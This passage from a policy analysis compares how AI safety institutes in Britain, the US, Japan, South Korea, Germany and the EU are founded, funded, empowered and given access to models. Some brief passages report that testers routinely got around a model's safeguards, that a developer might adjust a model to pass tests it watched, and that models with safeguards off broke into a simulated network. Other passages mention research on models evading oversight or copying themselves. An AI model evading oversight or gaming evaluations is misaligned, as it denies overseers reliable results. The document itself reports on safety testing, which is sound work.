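The paper also gave the institute three initial functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing safety research and sharing information. The institute could adjust its activities within its general mission. South Korea put a similar list into Article 12 of its AI Basic Act, whereas British ministers could change theirs by publishing another paper.

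In the paper, the government ruled out a regulatory role. It recognised that companies ran most tests of advanced models themselves and that no outsider could verify the results, so it offered independent testing without requiring it.

### What does it mean to be part of a department?

UK AISI has no legal personality of its own. The government is the legal party to its contracts for computing power, and a company with a claim over a leaked trade secret would have to sue the government.

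British ministers rarely need an act of Parliament to set up or close a team like the AI institute. The government can do much that a private person can, as long as no statute forbids it and Parliament has approved the money. But this doesn't let it oblige a company to hand over a model, because a private person couldn't do that either.

A reorganisation in July 2026 shows how much ministers can change this way. A new Prime Minister broke up DSIT, which Sunak had created in February 2023, and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, covers the institute's move in part of one sentence. In November the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

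The move may get the institute's findings to the Prime Minister sooner, but the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving DSIT's responsibilities around would create uncertainty and a loss of focus.

The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services, so UK AISI now shares a department with officials whose job is to spread the technology it tests. Its director, Henry de Zoete, used to advise the Prime Minister on AI, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's new AI Taskforce on security. These close ties to the centre of government may give the institute influence, but no statute protects it if ministers dislike its results.

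Ministers would find it harder to remove a body that Parliament had created. When they decided in March 2025 to abolish NHS England, which ran the health service under an act of Parliament, they needed new legislation to do it.

### NIST's general authority

NIST could open an AI safety institute because Congress had already assigned it work on AI. Its governing statute makes it responsible for measurement science and for helping industry develop standards. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a section on AI that requires NIST to support technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI systems. NIST's director may also support research on how to measure such systems and sign contracts and cooperative agreements for this purpose.

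These provisions give the work to NIST as a whole and do not mention a safety institute, but an office that develops tests for advanced models fits easily within them. J-AISI similarly relies on the law that governs its host, IPA. UK AISI has even less statutory support, because its parent department, DSIT, was itself created by a Prime Minister's reorganisation.

NIST can publish a method for measuring whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and it can agree with a developer to try the method on a new model. If the developer declines, the 2020 act does not give NIST the power to require the test.

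### What did the executive order add?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot give them powers beyond those provided by the Constitution or an act of Congress. Biden's order required the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, to develop guidelines for safe AI and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do. Two days later, during the Bletchley Park summit, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute to help with this work, although the order had not named the institute.

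The order also came close to creating a power to demand information. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to have the commerce secretary require developers of the most powerful models to report details of their training runs and the results of safety tests. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, which South Korea later chose for its enforcement decree. Like South Korea's act, the order gave the power to collect reports to a minister rather than the institute.

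In October 2024, Biden assigned more tasks to the institute itself, again without a vote in Congress. According to TIME, a national security memorandum directed it to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, on classified evaluations.

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the instruction to collect developers' reports. The institute survived because it did not depend on the order. NIST's authority came from acts of Congress, which a president cannot revoke, and the new commerce secretary could keep the office open.

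### Two new names in 2025

The British government renamed its institute first. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. At the same time, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up a team on the criminal misuse of AI and said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, according to Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The minister informed Parliament through a written statement, which involves no vote (DSIT, *AI Security Institute*).

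Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would stop focusing on bias and free speech and concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. The founding paper had listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy among the institute's early priorities for testing, but the government dropped some of that work fifteen months later.

But the institute kept more of its original programme than its new name implies. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed research on alignment, on controlling AI systems that may not behave as intended, and on whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight. It also studies how AI could influence people's views, which overlaps with the concern about manipulation in the founding paper.

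In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with regulation that held back innovators. The Commerce Department told CAISI to develop voluntary standards with industry, test models for risks to national security and assess AI from rival countries. It was also to represent American interests abroad against foreign rules that the department considered burdensome.

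This went further than the British change because it altered the body's aims toward other governments. The institute had helped launch the international network of safety institutes, but after it was renamed it had instructions to oppose some foreign regulation. Its technical work still continued, and the trade publication MeriTalk describes CAISI as having survived the change of administration with a new name and mission statement.

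The two cases support the claim that governments can easily redirect administrative bodies. Both governments did so within a year of taking office, and neither needed a vote. The cases are weaker evidence that such bodies are easy to destroy, since UK AISI has outlasted the government that founded it, the next Prime Minister and its original department, and CAISI has outlasted the President whose administration created it.

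However, both institutes survived under governments that still wanted them. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons is useful to ministers who care about national security, whatever they think of AI regulation. Surviving under a minister who saw no use for the work would be much harder. In January 2025, a month before the British government renamed UK AISI, TIME suggested that stability might be the institute's main advantage over its American counterpart.

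### Would a clause like Article 12 have prevented the changes?

If the British Parliament had copied South Korea's Article 12 into an act in 2023, that act would state that the technology secretary "may operate" an AI Safety Institute and would list the same tasks as the South Korean law.

The new name would have caused a small legal problem because the act would still contain the old one, but ministers could probably have used a working name. The Historic Buildings and Monuments Commission for England has called itself Historic England since 2015 without a change to its name in statute. In September 2025, Trump authorised the US Defense Department to use the title "Department of War" before Congress had changed its legal name. A commerce secretary who wanted to rename an AI Safety Institute could likewise have used the new name on its website without amending the statute.

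Changing priorities would have been even easier, because Article 12 lists analysing risks and researching ways to assess safety as tasks without specifying which risks. An institute that switched from studying bias to studying cyberattacks would still be doing both tasks. CAISI's work on standards and evaluation would also fit the list. Its instruction to oppose foreign regulation would fit less well, though a minister could classify it as international cooperation.

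Article 12 would therefore not have prevented either change in practice. It might have made each one more awkward, because critics could have asked why a body that the law called a safety institute had dropped "safety" from its name. But since the minister "may" operate the institute and doesn't have to, a government could have responded by closing it and opening a new body under another name.

A stronger clause could have required the minister to maintain the institute and to test for bias, so that dropping that work would breach the act unless Parliament amended it. The act could also have required an annual report to Parliament on each task, so that members would notice when one was dropped. But the institute would then find it harder to turn to new dangers, as J-AISI would with a narrow list of tasks.

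The protection a statute gives also depends on the country. A British government with a large majority can usually get a bill through Parliament, so a statute there mostly makes changes slower and more public. Bills are harder to pass in Congress, so an American statute is harder both to enact and to repeal. But an administration may act without a repeal. The Trump administration dismantled most of the US Agency for International Development in 2025, even though the agency had a basis in a 1998 act.

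### Bills to put CAISI into law

Members of Congress from both parties want to give CAISI a basis in statute. As of June 2026, Congress had not formally authorised it, according to the technology news site FedScoop. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress had nevertheless provided up to $10 million for the center in the 2026 financial year. The funding shows that legislators accept the center's existence, but it covers only one year and gives the center no lasting tasks.

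Four proposals from 2026 would go further.

| Proposal | What it would do for CAISI | Progress by the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Authorise it to promote voluntary standards | Reintroduced on 26 February |
| American Leadership in AI Act (House) | Establish it within NIST to develop standards and best practices | Introduced on 27 April and sent to committee |
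| Great American AI Act (House) | Put it into law, with a role in certifying auditors and $100 million a year for 2027–2029 | Discussion draft |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Put it into law under a new name, with $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | Science Committee approved it on 25 June |

The idea behind the Senate bill is the oldest of the four. Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, first introduced a version in 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. If Congress had passed that version, the name would have been set in statute and harder for Lutnick to change. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) uses CAISI's current name and places the center under a heading that begins with "voluntary". The bill would also create facilities for testing AI with the national laboratories, according to the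 Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026).

Democratic representative Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act covers much more than CAISI. BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) describes provisions on research infrastructure and on standards for reliable, secure and safe AI. The contents list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows that the first substantive section is about CAISI.

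The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would change CAISI's role the most. The draft lists Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan as sponsors. Frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and risk reports, and hire an independent organisation to audit their compliance. CAISI would certify the auditors, according to the news site Cybersecurity Dive.

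Certifying auditors would give CAISI some influence over companies that had never agreed to work with it. If it withdrew an auditor's certificate, for instance, the auditor's clients would need to find another auditor. But the audits would concern the duty to publish frameworks and reports, which is different from letting CAISI's own staff test an unreleased model.

The draft would leave CAISI under political control. The commerce secretary would appoint its director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Its standards work would remain voluntary and would build on the Trump administration's efforts to arrange government evaluations of models in partnership with industry. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, which makes it far more contentious than a bill that only gives CAISI a statutory basis.

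Obernolte's other bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is much narrower. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records that he introduced it on 18 June with five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved it a week later, and Roll Call reported the vote was unanimous. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted to authorise more than the proposed $20 million a year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would amend the 2020 act that already gives NIST much of its authority over AI.

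This bill would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A legislature can redirect an institute just as a minister can, but its decision is harder to reverse. If Congress wrote a narrow mission into law in 2026, a later president who wanted the center to study bias or loss of control might have to find the authority elsewhere in NIST's statutes or ask Congress to amend the law.

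After the committee's approval, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the President. In early December 2026, less than a month remained of the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any of the four proposals that has not become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

None of the four bills, as their sponsors and the press describe them, would require a developer to give CAISI access to a model before release. They would give the center a legal basis and functions, much as Article 12 does for the Korean AISI, but its testing would still depend on the developer's consent.

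### Should Britain's institute become a statutory body?

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, the British government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the government had not introduced a bill more than two years later. The campaign group ControlAI says that ministers had also promised to turn UK AISI into a statutory body.

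Supporters of a law disagree about what UK AISI should become. ControlAI wants an independent regulator with the power to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models, because companies' current commitments are voluntary. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making UK AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. It would develop tests and support outside assessments of companies' safety practices, without becoming a regulator.

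The Tony Blair Institute argues that regulatory powers would threaten UK AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. Developers may speak more openly about a model's weaknesses to researchers who cannot fine them. This is a good reason not to let the testers punish companies, but a weaker argument against any legal right of access. Parliament could give another body the power to demand access to a model and let UK AISI carry out the tests.

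In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. It had taken more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concludes that many existing laws may apply to AI but that no single body coordinates regulation. The committee also objects that large developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent the risks.

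The Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned that developers deal with UK AISI voluntarily and that it has no statutory power, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Britain's existing regulators cannot make up for this, because they have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release they consider too dangerous. A proposed body would set codes of practice and transparency requirements, monitor harm and punish companies that broke the rules. The public could also take concerns to it.

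The report discusses the regulator and UK AISI under separate headings, which suggests that the committee did not simply want to turn the institute into the regulator. The two would probably need each other. Under the committee's plan, systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Rijo reports that the proposed ban would cover very powerful AI that could cause widespread, serious harm, including by escaping human control. Someone would have to find out which models have that ability, and UK AISI already tests for it.

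Another parliamentary committee came closer to asking for a power to require information. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, compulsory incident reporting and any power to halt a model's deployment. The committee praises UK AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

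That last case is the most persuasive argument for legislation. A company has much more reason to ignore an unwelcome result shortly before a launch than to refuse a test it expects to pass. Even with a complete right of access, UK AISI could find a danger and have no way to delay the release. The committee believes that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks are acceptable. UK AISI's role would then be to supply the evidence.

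A British law would also need to cover foreign developers, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. It could apply to those that offer their models in Britain, as South Korea's act applies to companies operating in South Korea. But a company might then withhold a model from British customers, and the government would lose its legal authority over a model that could still endanger the country.

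Support for a statute was growing in the autumn of 2026. At an event in Parliament on 7 September, researchers and lawmakers called for a statutory footing for UK AISI and mandatory licences for developers of advanced AI, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not commit himself, writing to the business committee on 23 September only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

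## What do Germany's institute and the EU's AI Office show about legal design?

Germany's AI safety institute and the European Union's AI Office both began with an executive decision. The German institute can test only what companies agree to show it. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents from a developer, examine its model and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Those powers come from the EU's AI Act, not from the decision that set up the office. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the Act after that decision.

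### Germany starts with two existing agencies

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). Chancellor Friedrich Merz leads the council, which consists of ministers and representatives of the security agencies. It dates from the summer of 2025 and coordinates security policy, according to Zinn (2026). Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) ("Federal government founds safety institute for artificial intelligence") reported that the new institute would pool the government's capacity to analyse advanced AI models and their risks.

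Germany had endorsed the Seoul Statement more than two years earlier. According to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026), the subject gained wider attention there in 2026, when people began to ask whether criminals could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to attack the country's financial system.

DE-AISI started as a "virtual" institute that draws on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the country's cybersecurity agency, covers security. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, covers safety more broadly. A digital ministry spokesperson said in early August that the two agencies were already working as the institute's core, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the fullest legal account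 of the institute so far.

The German government formally announced the institute on 31 August, with Berlin as its first location. It held no ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) ("German AI safety institute starts work in Berlin"). The digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly, according to *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) on invest-in.berlin, the city's business promotion site.

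Article 87 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires a federal act to create a new independent federal authority. Germany's institute started as a joint project between BSI and BNetzA, which each already have their own act, so the government did not need to pass another as long as the work fit the two agencies' existing tasks. J-AISI similarly depends on the law governing its host, IPA.

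### A mandate that ministries can still rewrite

The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the plans had broadened by the end of August. The digital ministry intends to expand the institute's subjects and capacity in a second phase. DE-AISI is to examine the opportunities that advanced models offer Germany as well as their risks, and to pass security findings on to businesses and civil society.

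The ministries could widen the mandate within three months, and narrow it just as quickly, because no act had fixed it. Pralle and colleagues warn that this uncertainty may make a developer hesitate to open an unreleased model to an institute that could later take on regulatory work.

It is also undecided which models the institute should examine. Pralle and colleagues argue that it should examine more than the large general-purpose models that the EU's AI Act covers. A model trained on genomes, for instance, might help someone design a dangerous pathogen even if it cannot hold a conversation. But a very broad definition of "frontier AI" could leave the institute's staff with too many models to examine.

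The government has been clearer about what the institute will not do. The August announcement ruled out a regulatory role, and BSI has said that DE-AISI will not regulate or carry out market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wanted the same limit. In its June position paper, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), it also asked the government to keep the institute out of labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics, which other bodies already handle.

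However, both agencies behind the institute are regulators. BSI has enforcement powers in information security. BNetzA is the central German authority for the EU's AI Act under a German implementing act. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, was due to pass the implementing act on 11 June, three days after the council's decision (Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), "German implementation of the AI Act is coming").

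Pralle and colleagues fear that this closeness will discourage developers from sharing confidential material, and suggest that DE-AISI give BSI and BNetzA only general findings that do not identify a developer. That would be difficult in the first phase, because DE-AISI could hardly keep information from the two agencies while relying on them to do its work.

Germany could have left the testing of advanced models to the AI Office. The argument for a national institute is that each EU country remains responsible for its own national security, while the AI Office supervises models for the whole EU market. The AI Act defines "systemic risk" by a model's effect on that market, so a danger particular to Germany's power grid or armed forces might not count as one. Without its own testers, Germany would also have to rely on what foreign institutes chose to share.

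### What would a federally owned company change?

The government has not chosen a permanent legal form for DE-AISI. In July 2026 it told parliament that it could not yet give details. In another answer that October, it said it still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) ("Step-by-step expansion of the AI safety institute").

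The leading proposal would make Germany's institute a GmbH, a limited liability company, owned solely by the federal government. Pralle and colleagues model it on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which funds risky inventions and has to compete with private investors for people and projects. The government founded SPRIND as a GmbH in 2019, and the Bundestag gave it its own statute in 2023.

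German bodies that depend on federal money generally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. This rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, is a serious obstacle for an institute that competes with AI companies for staff. Section 5 of SPRIND's statute lets the company grant exceptions itself when it has compelling reasons. With the same clause, DE-AISI could make a researcher a binding offer without first asking a ministry.

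Federal funding is normally annual, which suits an office with steady costs better than an institute whose priorities can shift within weeks. The Federal Budget Code lets parliament designate some funds for *Selbstbewirtschaftung* (self-administration), which means the recipient can carry the money into later years and move it between projects within the approved purposes. SPRIND's statute applies this to 30% of its annual federal allocation. At the same rate, an institute with €60 million a year, the lowest figure in the German debate, could manage €18 million this way.

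**Accountability.** As sole shareholder, the government would appoint the company's executive director, and it could give instructions. It would also have extensive rights to information and would set out the institute's purpose and internal rules in the articles of association. The Bundestag would have less direct influence. It could question ministers and vote on the budget, but the government could rewrite the articles without the Bundestag's approval.

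A GmbH would also have legal personality, which the British and South Korean institutes lack. But the company form would not make the institute permanent, because a sole shareholder can dissolve its company.

A GmbH does not automatically bring the advantages in pay and budgeting either. Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages depend on the legislation behind the company, and leave open whether a public authority could have the same freedoms. This weakens the case for a company, because if the Bundestag has to pass an act anyway, it could perhaps write similar exceptions for an authority. The Federal Budget Code also allows the government to found a company only if it has an important interest in doing so and cannot achieve its purpose better and more economically in another way.

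The strongest remaining argument for a GmbH is speed. The constitutional rule on new authorities does not apply to private-law companies, so the government can found one first and ask for legislation later. Bitkom proposes creating the company quickly by cabinet decision, then passing an act to provide the exception on pay and, in the medium term, access to classified material. Until the act passes, DE-AISI might struggle to hire the experts it needs.

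None of these proposals would give DE-AISI the power to compel disclosure of information. Under German law, a private company can issue binding orders to outsiders only if a statute gives it that authority (*Beleihung*). The Bundestag could do so in an act on DE-AISI, but this would contradict the non-regulatory mandate that the government and industry both want.

### How the EU's AI Office got its powers

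The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 and placed it in its digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. Negotiators had agreed on the main points of the AI Act the month before, but the European Parliament did not vote on the final text until March, and the act entered into force on 1 August. The office therefore had staff and a list of tasks in its first months, but no power over any developer.

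Unusually, Article 3 of the AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and provides that every reference to the office means the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. The office has no legal personality, and a developer that receives one of its demands is legally dealing with the Commission.

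Under these rules, all providers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as keeping technical documentation, though open-source models are partly exempt. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, although a provider can argue that its model is an exception. This threshold is a tenth of South Korea's, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would exceed the European threshold but not the South Korean one.

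Four articles contain the main powers.

| Article of the EU's AI Act | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documentation and other information from a provider | To assess whether the provider complies with the act |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code | If the information under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
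| 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a risk needs serious concern after an evaluation |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For an intentional or negligent breach |

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for withholding information, giving misleading answers or denying access to a model, as well as for unsafe conduct. South Korea's minister, by contrast, must first find a breach and issue an order, and can fine the company only if it disobeys.

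The maximum fines also differ greatly in size. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million, while the South Korean maximum is about US$20,000 whatever the company's size. For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, the European maximum is a fixed €15 million. A fine that large could ruin a small firm, but the Commission must keep each fine proportionate. It must also hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

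Article 92 of the EU AI Act comes closest to what an AI safety institute would want. It lets the Commission evaluate a model with systemic risk without first suspecting a breach. The Commission can act on a warning from the act's scientific panel of independent experts, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests. The testers therefore need no legal powers of their own, because the Commission can demand access for them.

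The powers cover only general-purpose models, so a specialised genome model might not be covered. The act also does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before they release a model. If a provider misjudged a danger, the Commission might find out only when the model was already in use, though it could then order a recall.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. At the start of December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months, too short a time to show how firmly it will use them against a large developer.

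The EU also negotiated changes to the act in 2026, based on the Digital Omnibus, a Commission proposal from November 2025. Article 75 already lets the AI Office supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. The proposal would make the office solely responsible for many of these systems, so national authorities like BNetzA could not also supervise them.

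### Creation and powers are separate questions

The way a government creates a body does not determine that body's powers. The AI Office and DE-AISI both started inside an existing administration, without a vote in a legislature. European lawmakers then gave the Commission powers over developers and told it to exercise them through the AI Office, while Germany has decided that its institute should have no such powers.

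A statute does not necessarily give an institute power over developers either. SPRIND has its own act, which gives it freedom in pay and spending but no authority over other companies. A similar act for DE-AISI would secure its finances but leave it as dependent on developers' consent as it is now. Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act likewise gives the Korean AISI a legal basis and functions, but the minister holds the power to demand data.

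Neither the AI Office nor the Korean AISI legally holds the powers itself, but they also differ in their relationship to the body that does. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its staff can prepare a demand for documents and read the answer. The Korean AISI belongs to ETRI, outside the ministry, so it sees a developer's report only if the minister passes it on.

The AI Act protects the Commission's powers better than it protects the AI Office. Article 88 leaves the Commission free to organise itself, so it could rename the office or divide it up. The powers would survive because the Act treats every mention of the office as a mention of the Commission. Repealing those powers would require a vote of the European Parliament and agreement among the member states' governments.

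Separating testers from enforcers works only if findings can pass between them. Wählisch says Germany's unsettled questions include what happens when the institute's researchers uncover a serious risk. If DE-AISI discovered that a released model could shut down hospital networks, it could tell the government but could not make the developer act. Under the AI Act, BNetzA may ask the Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models when BNetzA's own supervisory work requires it. The Commission could then evaluate the model and restrict it.

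That route depends on BNetzA learning which model is dangerous. If DE-AISI followed the advice to share only general findings with the regulators, it would reassure developers, but BNetzA might not know enough to make the request. Germany could allow an exception for serious and urgent dangers, but developers would need to know in advance which dangers qualify.

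## Has a basis in statute brought more staff, money or access to models?

The Korean AISI is the only one of the four institutes named in an act, but it has far fewer evaluators than the British and American institutes and less money than any of the other three. UK AISI has no basis in statute, but it has the largest known budget and the longest record of testing models before release. A statute is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an institute to be well equipped, though it may still help.

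### Staff and money

The only public comparison of staff is in a September 2026 article in the South Korean newspaper Edaily, *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* ("AI safety evaluation staff: Britain 200, US 34, South Korea just 6"). Edaily also reported that the Korean AISI was well behind Britain, the United States and Japan in budget and computing power.

The British figure of 200 looks too high for evaluators alone and probably includes policy and operations staff, whereas the South Korean six are only those who carry out technical evaluations. In October of that year, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that UK AISI had more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Even with this lower figure, the gap is about 17 to one. The Korean AI Safety Institute's home page describes its three offices but gives no staff numbers.

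| Institute | Named in an act? | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | More than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, October 2026) | £66 million (the institute's website, 2026) |
| CAISI | No | 34 in evaluation (Edaily, September 2026) | Up to $10 million for 2026 (Congress) |
| J-AISI | No | Reported target of about 200 | More than the Korean AISI's (Edaily, September 2026) |
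| Korean AISI | Yes | 6 in technical evaluation (Edaily, September 2026) | A share of less than 30 billion won for all AI safety and trust work in 2027 |

The size of each country's economy does not explain these differences. South Korea's economy is about half the size of Britain's, but its institute has roughly a seventeenth as many technical staff. The United States has by far the largest economy of the four, but CAISI has 34 evaluators.

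British ministers arranged UK AISI's funding, computing access and higher pay without an act. Its £66 million is about $84 million at the exchange rate TIME used in 2025, or eight times what Congress provided for CAISI. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, according to its website. Pralle and colleagues point out that it pays better than the rest of the civil service.

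The best evidence on South Korea's spending is the science ministry's plan for 2027, which is to spend less than 30 billion won (about US$20 million) on AI safety and trust and more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure. Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly, obtained the figures from the ministry, and Park Jong-jin (2026) reported them in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* ("AI intrusions and hacking continue, but the safety budget is 224 times smaller than that for performance and infrastructure"). Even if the institute received the whole safety budget, it would have less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget.

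The ministry drew up the 2027 budget after Article 12 of the AI Basic Act took effect, and 2027 is the middle year of the government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028. If the article or the plan had greatly raised the institute's standing with budget officials, the 2027 figures should show some sign of it. But one budget is not much evidence, and the institute might have received even less without the article.

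J-AISI's budget is hard to isolate because some of its money has passed through other bodies. Prime Minister Takaichi has ordered an increase in its staff to match the British institute's, and the press reported this as a target of about 200 people. If J-AISI reaches that target, it will have grown without being mentioned in any act.

However, Takaichi gave that order at a meeting of the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, which the AI Promotion Act created. The act gave ministers a regular occasion to discuss AI policy and required them to adopt a plan, both of which helped J-AISI. A statute can thus help an institute indirectly by making senior politicians pay attention to its subject.

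The United States could soon offer a better test. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in statute and authorise $20 million a year for it, twice the 2026 amount. If the Act passed, researchers could compare the same institute before and after the change. But Congress would still have to approve the money each year, and could provide less than the authorised amount.

### Which developers give the institutes access?

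| Institute | Known agreements with developers | Testing before release? | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (2023) | Yes, with gaps | More than 30 models by April 2026 |
| CAISI | OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024) | Yes | Joint tests with UK AISI; Chinese models |
| J-AISI | Anthropic (October 2025) | Nothing public confirms it | International joint tests; none of its own by April 2026 |
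| Korean AISI | OpenAI (June 2026) | Nothing public confirms it for OpenAI | South Korean models and services |

In the first British agreement, in 2023, the three companies made a vague promise of "early or priority access", and officials then had to work out what that meant. According to TIME, the government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who obtained the weights could copy them. The companies refused, partly because other governments might then demand the same. Officials dropped the request and later admitted privately that it had been a mistake.

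The two sides also had to agree on privacy. The British testers would connect to the companies' own computers, and some researchers worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. The companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers would not enter classified information. They could instead ask a model about a harmless virus, for instance, and judge from its answers how much it could help with a dangerous one.

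By January 2025, UK AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By April 2026, it had tested more than 30, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2026, a minister told Parliament that the institute had worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including on Anthropic's Mythos (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

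UK AISI publishes only some of its results. TIME reported in 2025 that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often disclosed neither its findings nor whether companies had acted on them. But on 1 December 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It tested both models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so OpenAI must have cooperated.

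CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which cover access to models before deployment, date from when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It then tested a version of Claude jointly with UK AISI. The two institutes found that the model was better than any other they had tested at software engineering that might speed up AI research, and that testers could routinely get around its safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It did not need the company's consent because anyone can download the models' weights.

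The Asian institutes' agreements are newer, and less is known about them. J-AISI's agreement with Anthropic and the Korean AISI's with OpenAI provide for cooperation, but nothing public shows that either company must provide a model before release. The Korean institute has worked more with South Korean organisations, such as Kakao and the National Assembly.

The Korean institute is also building a national system for AI safety evaluation, as Jung Hyun-jung (2026) reported in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* ("AI takes 'stress tests' too"). Private companies already test some of the AI services that South Korean businesses use. Selectstar, for example, designs evaluations for particular services and attacks those services to find weaknesses. Private testing may let the institute save its few evaluators for models whose failure could harm the whole country.

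### What can a comparison of four institutes show?

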